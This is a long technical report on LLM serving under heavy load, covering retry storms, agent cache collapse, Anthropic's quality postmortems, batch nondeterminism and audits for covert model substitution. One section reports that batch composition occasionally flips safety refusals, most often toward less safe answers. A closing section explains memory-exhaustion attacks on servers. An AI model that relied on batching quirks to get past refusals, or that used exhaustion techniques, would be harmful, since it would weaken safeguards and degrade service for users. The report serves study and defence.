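Queue caps limit how many requests the server or proxy holds. For each remedy, the table shows how many of the calls made to Qwen2.5-7B during the surge received an answer.

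| Remedy | Service recovered | Surge calls answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 51–53% |
| Retry budget | Yes | 51–54% |
| Cap of 100 in vLLM, which refuses the rest | Yes | 41% |
| Cap of 100 at the proxy, newest first, with cancellation | Yes | 93–94% |
| Attaching retries, no cancellation | Yes | All |
| Attaching retries, cancellation after 10 seconds | Yes | All |

The retry budget restored service for later callers but did not help people caught in the surge. For calls made from two minutes after the surge, the service answered about 82% within 120 seconds with the budget alone, and over 99% with the budget and cancellation together. Cancellation could not end the retry storm by itself, but it saved capacity once the budget was limiting retries.

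Attaching retries to work already in progress got every call answered, although nearly half of the answers to surge calls took more than 120 seconds. This failed when the proxy cancelled abandoned work immediately, because vLLM had aborted the work before the retry arrived, and the service did not recover. Waiting 10 seconds before cancelling solved the problem because the clients always retried within 3 seconds. Since every client returned, the proxy never cancelled anything, so the test does not show how much work the delay would waste when many users leave for good.

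The results for queue caps fit the earlier simulations. At about 2.8 calls a second, vLLM clears a queue of 100 in about 36 seconds, well within the timeout. A queue of 338 takes the full 120 seconds, and with that cap the service recovered in only one of two runs, whether or not cancellation was on. With the smaller cap, the service answered fewer surge calls than with no control at all, probably because it refused calls so quickly. A client that paused for at most 3 seconds between attempts could use up all four in about ten seconds and give up before the surge ended.

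A cap at the proxy worked differently because the proxy kept the excess requests in its own queue. When it sent them on in order of arrival, the long wait simply moved from the server to the proxy, and service did not recover. Service did recover when the proxy sent the newest requests first, because their clients had the most time left before timing out.

The right remedy depends on how useful a late answer is. An agent that cannot finish a long task without a particular answer benefits most from attaching retries, with a short delay before cancellation. An answer that takes several minutes may be useless to someone chatting with a model, so a retry budget with cancellation is probably better in that case.

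Refusing requests once a queue reaches its limit suits work that can wait elsewhere. At Meta, Novotny and colleagues keep refused requests in a durable queue outside the model servers and resend them later. Every 15 seconds, their system raises the sending rate by 3% if the servers are refusing no more than 2% of requests, and otherwise lowers it. In a comparison on live traffic, it handled one task with 43% fewer H100s than an older system that sent requests at a fixed rate, though low-priority work waited longer at the busiest times.

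If new requests alone exceed capacity for many minutes, the operator may do best to stop all retries. RetryGuard, the system that Tavori and colleagues built, does this automatically when the share of refused requests stays high, and allows retries again when it falls. They compared it with Amazon's standard retry setting at 150–200% of normal load. Both left about 19% of requests refused, so the extra retries under the standard setting brought almost no benefit, but that setting cost more than three times as much to run.

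An operator can combine attaching retries to running work with a retry budget, as long as the proxy checks for running work before applying the budget. When Zhang and Wang applied the budget first, the proxy refused over 1,100 retries in each run, more than half of which could have joined work in progress.

Attaching also requires the proxy to match each retry to its original call. OpenAI's Python library numbers its retries but does not send an identifier for the call, so developers have to add one. If a service has several proxies, they must share their records or send every retry to the proxy that handled the first attempt.

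## A ten-minute surge of AI agents that slows a service for an hour

A server can stay overloaded after a surge even if no client retries. This can happen with AI agents because each call relies on work the server stored from the previous one. In *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) doubled the number of agents for ten minutes on a server that easily handled its normal load. The server was still slow an hour after the surge ended.

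### How agents rely on stored work

An agent resends the whole conversation so far with each call, along with the result of the last tool it used. Lu and colleagues replayed 216 recorded sessions, each containing all of an agent's calls for one task. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line work. The sessions contained 7,108 calls, or about 33 each. The median prompt was 25,600 tokens long, and the median answer was 160. Across all prompts, 98% of the tokens were repeated from the previous call.

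Commercial agents show the same pattern. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026) cites a trace of the programming assistant Copilot that contains 761 million calls in 13.5 million sessions, or about 56 calls per session. In the Claude Code and Codex sessions that *TraceLab* recorded, calls had a median of 119,000 stored tokens and 875 new ones. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) reports that at one company, Claude Code's prompts to Anthropic's Opus averaged about 480,000 tokens, 99.3% of which Anthropic already had in storage.

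These savings come from prefix caching. The server keeps a request's KV cache after the request ends and, when it needs space, discards whatever has gone unused longest. If the next call begins with the same text, the server processes only the new part, which is about 500 tokens of the median Terminal-Bench prompt. *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* (Huang and Liu, 2026) reports that, on an AMD GPU, prefill for a 21,600-token conversation took about 2 seconds from scratch and about 0.15 seconds when the server had cached the earlier part.

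Prefix caching lets an operator serve far more agents on each GPU, but only while the cache keeps working.

### Ten minutes at twice the load

Lu and colleagues ran the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on two Nvidia H100 GPUs, one for prefill and one for decode. The prefill GPU could store 1.09 million tokens. Forty-two sessions were active at the start, and new ones arrived at random, at an average of 3.3 a minute.

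At this rate the server stayed healthy. Lu and colleagues then replayed the same arrivals with extra sessions between minutes 15 and 25. The server recovered within twenty minutes after a 33% surge (about 11 extra sessions), but did not recover in the hour after a 100% surge (about 33 extra sessions).

| | Healthy server | After the 100% surge |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate (share of prompt tokens found in the cache) | 0.95 | 0.27 |
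| Median time to first token | 0.2 s | about 60 s |
| Prompt tokens to process from scratch, per second | 2,500 | 28,000–35,000 |
| Useful completions per hour, among sessions that arrived in the next hour | 138 | 17 |

A completion counted toward goodput only if the session took at most four times as long as on an idle server and the tokens of its answers arrived at a steady pace. The server lost 88% of its goodput. It still completed 80% as many calls as in the run without a surge, so most agents were making progress, but far too slowly.

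To find out what kept the server slow, Lu and colleagues sent it a burst of short sessions at four times the normal rate for ten minutes. On a healthy server, each session would have finished within five minutes. When the burst ended, about 110 sessions were active, 65 of them from the burst, and the median time to first token was about 9 seconds.

In one run, Lu and colleagues then ended all the burst sessions, and service recovered within two minutes. In the other, they let those sessions finish, which took up to 25 more minutes, while ordinary sessions piled up. The hit rate recovered briefly when the last burst session finished, then fell again. By minute 90, the server had 2.4 times as many ordinary sessions as it would have had without the burst.

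Both runs had the same arrivals and were in much the same state when the burst ended, so the leftover sessions explain the different outcomes. If the burst had harmed the server in some other way, such as by leaving a program in a faulty state, ending those sessions would probably not have fixed it. In the run where the leftover sessions finished, the slowdown outlasted them because enough ordinary sessions had accumulated by then to keep it going.

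This test doesn't show that the cache was responsible, since a session that ends stops both competing for the cache and sending work. To separate the two effects, Huang and Liu sent the same burst to a server with prefix caching turned off, running at about 80% of its reduced capacity. The backlog rose and then shrank. With prefix caching on, they compared twelve pairs of runs that were identical except that one run in each pair included a five-minute burst. In nine pairs, the run with the burst stayed slow to the end while the other stayed healthy, and the reverse never happened.

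In *Inside the Trap*, Valse and Jannesari (2026) independently found the same failure. They sent 200 sessions within a minute to servers with various GPUs, models and serving programs. In all 30 runs the hit rate fell to zero and stayed there until the run ended about two hours later, while the 30 matching runs without a burst stayed healthy. These repetitions matter because Lu and colleagues appear to have run each of their hardware tests only once. All three groups worked in laboratories with at most four GPUs, and none reports such a failure at a commercial service.

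### How slow sessions crowd the cache

By Little's law, a session on the healthy server lasts 42 / 3.3, or about 13 minutes, since 42 sessions are active and 3.3 arrive each minute. If slower calls double that time, about 84 sessions will be active, even though agents arrive no faster.

Every active session needs its conversation in the cache, even while the agent waits for a tool. Lu and colleagues call the combined length of these conversations the working set. As the working set grew, the cache hit rate fell gradually from 0.95 to 0.80, then dropped to about 0.3 when the working set reached roughly twice the size of the cache. If the active sessions averaged 35,000 tokens, for example, the drop would come at about 59 sessions. If none of the extra sessions had finished, the smaller surge would have raised the number of active sessions from 42 to about 53, and the larger one to about 75.

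Beyond the drop, the slowdown feeds itself:

1. Slow calls keep each session active longer, because it ends only after its last call.
2. New sessions keep arriving, so the working set grows.
3. The server runs out of cache space and discards conversations, often those of agents waiting for a tool.
4. When those agents return, the server has to process their conversations from the beginning, which slows all calls further.

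A shortage of memory on the decode GPU made the slowdown worse. SGLang, the program that ran the model, reserves space in that memory for a request before prefill begins. After the larger surge, requests still waiting for prefill held two thirds of the memory. The memory was 97% full, but the GPU was generating only half as many answers at once as in the run without a surge.

Lu and colleagues describe the number of active sessions with one equation:

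dN/dt = λ − X(N)/K

N is the number of active sessions, including those waiting for tools, and dN/dt is its rate of change. New sessions arrive at rate λ (lambda). The server completes X(N) calls per minute when N sessions are active, and a session makes K calls on average, so sessions finish at a rate of X(N)/K per minute.

With 33 calls per session, the server has to complete about 109 calls a minute to keep up with 3.3 new sessions. After the larger surge it managed about 80% of that, enough to finish 2.64 sessions a minute:

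dN/dt = 3.3 − 2.64 = 0.66 sessions a minute

By this estimate the server gains about 40 sessions an hour, nearly as many as it had in total when it was healthy.

The equation also shows why the same arrival rate can be safe before a surge and too high after it. With few sessions active, each additional one raises X(N), because more agents are sending calls. Once the working set outgrows the cache, each additional session lowers X(N). Sessions can therefore finish as fast as they arrive at two different values of N. The lower value is stable, so N returns to it after a small change. The higher value is a tipping point, above which sessions finish more slowly than they arrive and N keeps growing.

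At higher normal loads, the two values are closer together, so a smaller surge is enough to cause failure. In Lu and colleagues' simulations, one group of GPUs running at half the load that would overload it without a surge failed only after a 300% surge. Close to that load, a 50% surge was enough, and a smaller system failed after a 25% surge. In two traces from Alibaba's cloud, which Lu and colleagues scaled down to a single deployment, traffic in the busiest ten minutes was 16–49% above the hourly average. Ordinary fluctuations therefore seem dangerous mainly to servers that already run near their limit. However, two of Huang and Liu's twelve runs without a burst also collapsed, at about 70% of capacity.

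Once a server is past the tipping point, a modest cut in arrivals may not be enough for it to recover. Lu and colleagues simulated a system receiving arrivals at half its overload rate, then hit it with a 300% surge. It recovered when they cut arrivals to a tenth of the overload rate, but not when they cut them to a fifth. For an operator, the cut that worked would have meant turning away four out of five normal arrivals.

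Valse and Jannesari found that an operator who relies on the equation can misjudge how far to cut arrivals. On their stuck servers, which reused nothing, the backlog grew only about two thirds as fast as the equation predicts from the capacity they measured with caching off. A stuck server spends much of its time on sessions in their first few calls, when conversations are short and take little computation, so it finishes sessions faster than it could with a normal mix. In three tests, Valse and Jannesari cut arrivals to slightly below the rate at which sessions had been finishing, and all three servers were still stuck an hour and three quarters later. Lu and colleagues' server kept some reuse even at its worst, so the equation's error may differ there.

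### Why utilisation and queues gave little warning

Before the surge, the prefill GPU was running at a twelfth of its capacity, and the decode GPU was also well below its limit. Queues were short, and running requests left plenty of memory free. Operators commonly use these measures to decide when to add machines or turn requests away.

All of them track requests, but an agent that is waiting for a tool has no request in progress. It isn't in a queue and uses no computing power, yet it will soon need its conversation from the cache. On the healthy server, a session of 13 minutes and 33 calls took about 23 seconds per call. The server began each answer in about 0.2 seconds and most answers were short, so tools probably accounted for most of that time. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) found that sessions in three deployed applications also spent far more time idle than running,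 and the system kept their state while they were idle. Users took some of that idle time to think or to approve a step.

After the collapse, busy GPUs and long waits look like ordinary overload, so an operator may wait for it to pass or slow down new traffic. Huang and Liu found that neither was likely to restore the cache. They advise operators to watch the hit rate and the number of active sessions relative to the cache's capacity. The number of sessions probably gives the earlier warning, since the hit rate in Lu and colleagues' tests was still 0.80 just before it dropped.

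### BASIN: deciding which sessions may start

Limits on individual accounts don't prevent this failure, because many agents can overfill the cache while each stays within its allowance. Anthropic's rules for outside agent tools, for example, affect how much a subscriber's agents may use but not how many sessions share a server. A cap on simultaneous requests, such as DeepSeek's, does not count agents that are waiting for tools.

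Lu and colleagues built a controller called BASIN that decides when to admit whole sessions. When a session makes its first call, BASIN predicts the conversation's maximum length from the task description and the length of the first prompt. It admits the session only if that length, added to the predicted lengths of all the sessions already admitted, fits within a budget. The budget depends on the size of the cache, and BASIN adjusts it as the hit rate changes. Admitted sessions run to the end, while others wait without taking up any cache.

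BASIN also gives each session a fixed priority, and the lowest number goes first:

priority = arrival time in seconds + predicted length / 30

A session with a predicted length of 40,000 tokens gets 1,333 seconds added to its arrival time, and one with 10,000 tokens gets 333. The small session therefore goes first if it arrives less than 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, after the large one. Favouring small sessions fits more of them into the cache. Each session's total stays fixed, so sessions that arrive late enough can't overtake a large one.

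BASIN enlarges the cache by storing conversations in idle memory on the decode GPUs, and running requests can reclaim that memory when they need it. If sessions keep arriving faster than the server can finish them even at its maximum rate, BASIN sheds load. Once the first session in line has waited 15 minutes, BASIN begins refusing waiting sessions, lowest priority first.

The version of BASIN that Lu and colleagues tested on real GPUs did not use predictions. It ranked sessions by arrival time and admitted them based on the current length of their conversations. In four tests with fivefold surges on four Nvidia H200 GPUs, it delivered 2.35–3.59 times as many useful completions as SGLang with HiCache, which extends the cache into ordinary memory, and 1.20–1.70 times as many as Continuum, the best of the existing systems in those tests. On Terminal-Bench, the median wait for a first call was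 at most 18 seconds with BASIN and 3 to 6 minutes with Continuum. On two H100s, which ran out of decode capacity before the cache failed, BASIN and Continuum performed almost equally, with 56.7 and 55.3 useful completions an hour.

Lu and colleagues tested the full version, which uses predictions, only in simulation. In six surge scenarios it delivered 1.20–2.05 times as many useful completions as the best alternative. When they switched it on after a server was already stuck, nearly all sessions eventually finished, but clearing the backlog took 103–128 minutes.

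The simulator's results were within 12% of most of the hardware runs that Lu and colleagues set aside to check it. It overestimated the results of two of BASIN's rivals by about a third and predicted 2.6 times the real result for a combination of existing methods. These errors favoured the alternatives, so they don't suggest that the simulations exaggerate BASIN's lead. The value of the predictions still needs to be tested on real GPUs.

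### Pausing agents that have already started

BASIN controls which sessions start, while two proposals from earlier in 2026 can also pause an agent between calls. *CONCUR* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method that computers use to avoid congesting the internet. It allows two more agents at a time while less than 20% of the cache is in use, and halves the number allowed when more than 50% is in use and the hit rate is below 20%. It finished batches of agent tasks up to 4.09 times as fast as SGLang alone, but no new agents arrive during a batch.

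When memory runs short, *ThunderAgent* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) pauses agents that are waiting for tools, so that agents with a call in progress keep their cache. This raised throughput by a factor of about 1.5 to 3.6, and Nvidia has adopted the system in its serving software, Dynamo.

CONCUR and ThunderAgent both had weaknesses in Lu and colleagues' surge tests. When the cache had only GPU memory, the hit rate fell to 0.33 before CONCUR reduced the number of agents, even though Lu and colleagues had set it to react at 70% instead of 20%. The hit rate is a late signal because it falls only after the server has discarded the conversations. ThunderAgent kept the hit rate high on Terminal-Bench, but new sessions typically waited about half an hour for their first call. Lu and colleagues adapted both systems to their own setup, so the original versions might have done better.

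Pausing is most useful once a server is stuck. Huang and Liu compared remedies on seven such cases. Limiting new sessions alone resolved only one, because the sessions already admitted kept pushing one another's conversations out of the cache. Pausing some of those sessions as well resolved all seven in under five minutes. To do this, a controller adds up the sizes of all active sessions' conversations. If the total exceeds 95% of the cache, it pauses agents as they finish a call, and it resumes them when they fit within 75%. The server usually has to run one full prefill for a resumed agent, but the agent's later calls can use the cache again.

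Valse and Jannesari also paused sessions that had already started, by capping the number of active sessions. This rescued all nine of their stuck servers without refusing any sessions, and the servers stayed healthy after the cap ended. Paused sessions waited about 6 to 9 minutes on average. In Huang and Liu's tests, sessions that arrived during the recovery took a median of 11.6 minutes, compared with 3.8 minutes on a server that had never collapsed. Without any control, none of those sessions finished before the test ended.

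Pausing cannot help a server that receives more work than it can handle even with a full cache. When Huang and Liu tested a larger model, their method brought the hit rate back above 0.9, but the queue kept growing because sessions arrived slightly faster than the GPU could finish them. The operator would then need to add GPUs or refuse some sessions. Huang and Liu also tried extra cache space alone, adding 128 gibibytes of ordinary memory, which could hold about 900,000 more tokens. Four of six servers still collapsed after a burst, though later than they did without the added memory.

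## When load changes the answers as well as the waiting time

A service that stays up under heavy load may still give worse answers. In September 2025 and again in April 2026, Anthropic confirmed complaints that Claude's answers had got worse. Changes meant to balance load or reduce delays contributed to both episodes, though Anthropic did not blame a lack of computing power for either.

### Three bugs in August 2025

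Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* dates the first bug to 5 August 2025, when the company began routing some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. Anthropic had configured those servers for an upcoming feature that would allow prompts of up to a million tokens, and they gave worse answers to ordinary short prompts. At first the bug affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change unintentionally sent more short prompts to those servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, they received 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

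About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server, but some were affected much more than others. Anthropic's routing is "sticky", meaning the server that answers one message usually answers the follow-ups too. If 16% of conversations land on the wrong servers and stay there, about one person in six gets poor service throughout and the rest notice nothing. Without sticky routing, nearly everyone who sent 50 messages would have about eight go to the wrong servers. The uneven effect helps explain why users' reports contradicted one another.

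The second bug came from a faulty configuration of Google's TPUs, one of the three kinds of chip that run Claude. From 25 August, the servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An English answer might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic reversed the configuration on 2 September.

The third bug depended partly on batch size, which rises and falls with traffic. Anthropic deployed new code for choosing the next token on 25 or 26 August (it gives both dates). The code removed an old workaround and exposed a fault in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. This method sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected its Haiku 3.5 model and switched to an exact method, which is slightly less efficient.

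Anthropic's benchmarks, safety tests and usual practice of trying changes on a small group first did not catch the bugs, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the engineers did not immediately connect them with the load-balancing change.

A test that measured average quality could easily have missed the first bug early on. Suppose the wrong servers answered 60% of test questions correctly instead of 90%. If 0.8% of requests went to them, the average score would fall by about a quarter of a point, much less than the random error of a test with 1,000 questions. If 16% did, the score would fall by almost five points, but only a test that went through the live routing system would detect the drop. Anthropic promised to run quality tests continuously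 on its production systems.

Anthropic also listed the problem on its status page. *Model output quality* (2025) dates the resolution to 17 September, six weeks after the first bug appeared.

### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

A second decline in quality affected Claude Code and two related products, but not the API. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (23 April 2026) attributes it to three changes in the software around the model.

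On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was much faster on most tasks and only slightly less intelligent. Users soon complained that Claude Code had become less capable. Anthropic first made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the default, so the company restored high effort on 7 April.

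The second change, on 26 March, was meant to make sessions resume faster after an hour's break by deleting the model's old reasoning once, when the user returned. Because of a bug, Claude Code also deleted the reasoning at every later turn, so Claude lost track of why it had made its earlier choices and began to repeat itself. The deletions also meant that requests no longer matched the stored work from earlier calls, which Anthropic believes is why some users' allowances ran out unusually fast. Anthropic had also announced the peak-hour limits on 26 March, so these users could not easily tell whether the limits or the bug was responsible.

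Two unrelated experiments made this bug hard to reproduce inside the company, and engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. They fixed it on 10 April.

On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to make Claude less wordy. It limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance. They withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

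Anthropic wrote that it "never intentionally" degrades its models. That is consistent with its account, since the model itself stayed the same, but Anthropic deliberately traded some quality for speed when it lowered the default effort setting. Less reasoning also saves computing power, and Anthropic made the change in the same month that it began to ration Claude at peak hours. However, the company gave delay as its main reason and did not mention a shortage of capacity. It also announced the change inside Claude Code, let users choose a higher setting and applied the new default at all hours, none of which fits a secret response to load.

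### How batch size changes the arithmetic

An answer can also change with load when nothing is broken. Computers round numbers to a fixed number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, explain how this order depends on the batch. With only one request, a GPU may split a sum of four numbers between two of its processors to keep both busy. With many requests, each processor has enough work and adds all four numbers itself. Suppose the numbers are 1,000, 4, 4 and 4, and the GPU keeps three significant digits:

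split between processors: (1,000 + 4) + (4 + 4) = 1,000 + 8 = 1,010

added in sequence: ((1,000 + 4) + 4) + 4 = 1,000

In the second sum, rounding removes each 4 before the next one is added. Real differences are usually much smaller, but when two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks. The rest of the answer then builds on that choice.

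Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports a 2025 experiment that shows the effect. Researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, set to always choose the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

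The researchers then replaced the GPU's routines with batch-invariant ones, which add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers came out identical, but the new routines were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model on one GPU, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with standard vLLM and 55 seconds with the new routines, or 42 after the researchers improved one of them.

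Several groups have since tried to reduce this slowdown. Zhao and colleagues found that batch-invariant routines can cut a server's throughput by up to 74%, a loss that would require almost four times as many GPUs for the same work. Their system keeps the fast routines but processes each prompt separately and pads every decode batch to the same size. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server that generates tokens the fast way, checks them and redoes any that differ.

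*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) keeps many of the fast routines but stops the server from switching between them as the batch changes. It took 4–17% longer per output token than a standard server, whereas the existing deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. An operator has to tune it for the expected traffic, and it can become much slower if the traffic changes.

Xin and colleagues also tested whether a busier server gives worse answers. They gave 1,319 school mathematics problems to two models running on a standard server, sending 8 requests at a time, then 64, then all at once.

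| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems whose text changed with load | 790 | 484 |
| Problems whose final answer changed | 33 | 16 |
| Correct with 8 at a time | 93.7% | 94.7% |
| Correct with 64 at a time | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| Correct with all at once | 94.0% | 94.6% |

Load changed the wording of many solutions and a few final answers, but the models solved about as many problems when the server was busy as when it was not. Rounding can therefore explain why someone gets a different answer in the afternoon than at night, but not why answers would be worse on average in the afternoon.

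### Shorter answers and smaller models

An operator can also give up some quality to keep a busy service fast, and this sometimes benefits users. *Late but Valuable* (2026) tested a model that had to answer before a deadline. With reasoning, the model gave a valid answer in time in about 79% of cases when 8 requests ran at once, but in only 1.4% when 56 did. Quick answers without reasoning always arrived in time.

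*beLLMan* (Reddy, Deshmukh and colleagues at Microsoft, October 2025) proposes a controller that shortens answers during congestion. It tracks the average time between output tokens, which rises early as a server fills up. Once this time passes a threshold, the controller predicts how many words each new answer would normally have and reduces that number by 5%, or by up to 20% if congestion gets worse. It then adds an instruction to the prompt to write exactly the reduced number of words. For a summary that would normally have 400 words, a 10% reduction means the instruction specifies 360.

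Reddy and colleagues tested the beLLMan controller on a server with eight H100 GPUs, using the open model Gemma-3 27B to summarise research papers. Requests finished up to eight times faster with the controller than without it. During the congested period, the server completed 19% more requests and used about 25% less energy.

The median reduction in answer length was only 8%. Such a small cut can save so much waiting because the server was only slightly overloaded. It began to fall behind at 2.4 requests a second, and the test traffic peaked at 2.5. If capacity rises in proportion as answers get shorter, an 8% cut raises the limit to about 2.6, just above the peak. When traffic peaked at 3.5 requests a second, some queueing returned.

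To measure the loss of quality, Reddy and colleagues had OpenAI's model o3 judge how much of a normal summary's content each new summary preserved. The median score was 87% while beLLMan was shortening answers and 88% while it was not. This result applies only to summaries. They suggest exempting programming from shortening, since shorter output could introduce errors, and Anthropic's experience with word limits in April supports that advice.

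A busy service can also send requests to a smaller model, or to a quantized one, which stores its numbers with fewer digits and so needs less memory. This can save more computing power than trimming answers, but the user gets a different and perhaps less capable model. Reddy and colleagues mention both options but don't name a provider that uses them at busy times. DeepSeek's switch from V4 Pro to V4.1-Flash in September 2026 applied to all requests, so it was not a fallback for busy hours.

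### Do providers secretly weaken their models?

Many users suspect that providers save computing power at busy times by quietly serving a weaker model. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 postmortem that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. It has a commercial interest in saying so, but outside measurements mostly support the claim.

The main evidence for the suspicion is Tschisgale and Wulff's *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026). They gave a fixed version of OpenAI's GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for almost three months. They report that regular cycles accounted for about 20% of the variation in its average score. They suggest that the cause might be how providers respond to daily and weekly changes in load.

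Chance can explain most of this result. Tschisgale and Wulff found no cycle of exactly 24 hours, but they found six others, from 8.6 hours to 7.3 days, and interpreted several of them as a daily rhythm that changes over the week. However, they tested about 88 frequencies, each with a 5% chance of appearing significant by accident, so we would expect four or five to pass even if the time of day had no effect.

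The total variation is also about what chance would produce. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.26, so random sampling alone should give averages of ten a variance of 0.26² / 10, or about 0.0068. The strength Tschisgale and Wulff report for the six cycles implies a total variance of about 0.0069, so time of day can explain very little of it.

A much broader test, reported by Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, found almost no effect. They analysed about 50,000 answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini between March and May 2026, a period that includes Claude's peak-hour limits. For each system, the hour of day explained at most 0.11% of the variation in whether an answer was correct, after accounting for the question and the means of access. The study was not designed to compare busy and quiet hours, and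 many of the questions were easy for these models, so it could have missed a small decline. In a smaller five-day test of GPT-4.1, described in *Agents of Discovery* (2025), answers came faster at the weekend, but average performance was fairly stable.

Wang and colleagues did find that the chat websites scored an average of 3.4 percentage points lower than the APIs on the same questions. The cause is unclear because providers do not disclose exactly which version of a model answers on their websites. Someone who chooses a chatbot by its published API scores may therefore get worse answers than expected from its website at any time of day.

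A better test would send the same varied questions to one named version of a model at busy and quiet hours over several weeks. To choose the hours, testers could use *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), which found that requests to the hosted open models it studied peaked between 3 and 4 p.m. and were lowest between 6 and 8 a.m. They would fix the comparison in advance and, as a control, run the same questions on an open model on their own machine, where other users would not affect the load. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 89% correct, they would need nearly 15,000 independent answers from each period. Asking the same questions in both periods could reduce that number.

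Lower scores at busy hours would still not reveal the cause. Auditors have therefore developed ways to recognise a substitute model from its text. *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a method that usually detected a substitute, even when the substitute answered only 10% of requests. On 26 services that used no substitute, the method raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a way to detect when a 4-bit copy of a small model replaces the 16-bit original, but it works only with prompts that invite varied answers. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) addresses another way a provider could save resources, by delivering less reasoning than the customer bought.

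These methods are easiest to apply to open models, because an auditor can run the genuine model for comparison. For Claude or ChatGPT, the most direct evidence would be the provider's own records of which model, precision and reasoning effort it used for each request. An independent auditor could compare the records from busy and quiet hours. If the provider used deterministic serving, such as Detent, the auditor could also rerun selected requests on the same setup and check whether every token matched.

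### Whether refusals change with load

If load can change an answer, it might also change whether a model refuses a dangerous request. Kadadekar (2026) tested this in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* by sending the same prompts in batches of 1 to 32. In the first study, of three small models, automatic scoring found changes in 0.51% of safety results and 0.14% of results on ordinary questions. Kadadekar then reviewed 63 of the changed cases by hand and found only 17 real changes in behaviour, which lowers the overall rate to about 0.16%, or one in 600.

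A larger study of 15 models found no general tendency for batching to affect safety more than other behaviour. Among the safety results that changed, 159 went from compliance to refusal and 81 went the other way. The rate of such changes ranged from zero to 2.39% across models. The models whose wording changed most with batch size also had the most changes in refusals.

The effect seems to come from rounding. Kadadekar reran 55 suspect cases on an H100. With standard vLLM, 22 results changed, all on safety prompts, while none changed with batch-invariant routines.

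Another experiment varied the other requests in the batch. It found no overall effect, though it could have missed one smaller than 4.7 percentage points. Of the 31 changes it found, 28 made the model less safe. That imbalance is a reason to repeat the test, but Kadadekar could confirm in only 22% of cases that the requests had run together.

These results come from small models on test machines, so they do not show how Claude or ChatGPT behaves during a surge. They also cover only the model's own refusals, not separate safety classifiers. If one of OpenAI's classifiers became overloaded, the company would have to either withhold answers or release them unchecked. It faced a similar choice when Codex's rate limiter failed.

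## Requests designed to exhaust a server's memory

A server that admits every request that fits in memory can lose up to half of its output to evictions, even if all its users are honest. An exhaustion attack exploits this weakness. Unlike the floods of network traffic that hit DeepSeek in January 2025, it needs only a modest number of requests, and each can look ordinary.

### How honest requests outgrow the memory

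*Service-Induced Congestion in Memory-Constrained LLM Serving* models a server that follows the common practice of admitting new requests whenever they fit in memory at that moment. When the running requests outgrow the memory, the server evicts those that have made the least progress and puts them back in the queue to start again.

Suppose the memory holds 150,500 tokens, and every prompt and every answer is 100 tokens long. The server reserves room for the next token, so a request takes up 101 tokens in its first step and 200 in its last, or 150.5 on average. If the requests start at evenly staggered times, 1,000 of them fit in memory, and 10 finish at each step.

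Now suppose all the requests run in lockstep, so they reach 200 tokens at the same time. Only about 752 requests of that size fit in memory, so about 752 finish every 100 steps, an average of about 7.5 per step. Since each request needs only 101 tokens at first, the server starts about 1,490 in each round and evicts almost half before they finish.

For a memory of M tokens, prompts of l0 tokens and answers of l1 tokens, the number of requests finished per step is:

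staggered = M / (l1 × (l0 + (l1 + 1)/2))

lockstep = M / (l1 × (l0 + l1))

Dividing the lower rate by the higher one gives the share of output that survives:

lockstep / staggered = (l0 + (l1 + 1)/2) / (l0 + l1)

In the example this is 150.5 / 200, or about 75%. The researchers derive the same ratio and prove that no repeating pattern in their model does worse than lockstep. The ratio approaches one half as answers become longer relative to prompts. With 100-token prompts and 2,000-token answers, it is 52%.

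Long prompts make the loss much smaller. For the average request that Nixon and colleagues recorded, with 5,800 input tokens and 410 output tokens, the ratio is 97%. However, the model leaves out the work of reprocessing evicted prompts, which is greatest for long prompts.

Lockstep develops because small differences in how many requests finish together grow over time. When 10 requests finish in the staggered state, they free 2,000 tokens. The other 990 requests each grow by one token, which leaves exactly enough room for 10 new requests. If 11 finish instead, they free 2,200 tokens and leave room for almost 12 new ones. When those 12 finish together a hundred steps later, they leave room for about 14. Eventually one group outgrows the memory and the evictions begin.

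The researchers proved that when identical requests are always waiting, almost every starting state ends in lockstep. They also simulated random arrivals at a server that could finish 1.64 requests per step when they were staggered and 1.00 when they were in lockstep. When 1.40 requests arrived per step, the queue kept growing, even though this load would be safe according to a capacity formula like that of Nie and colleagues.

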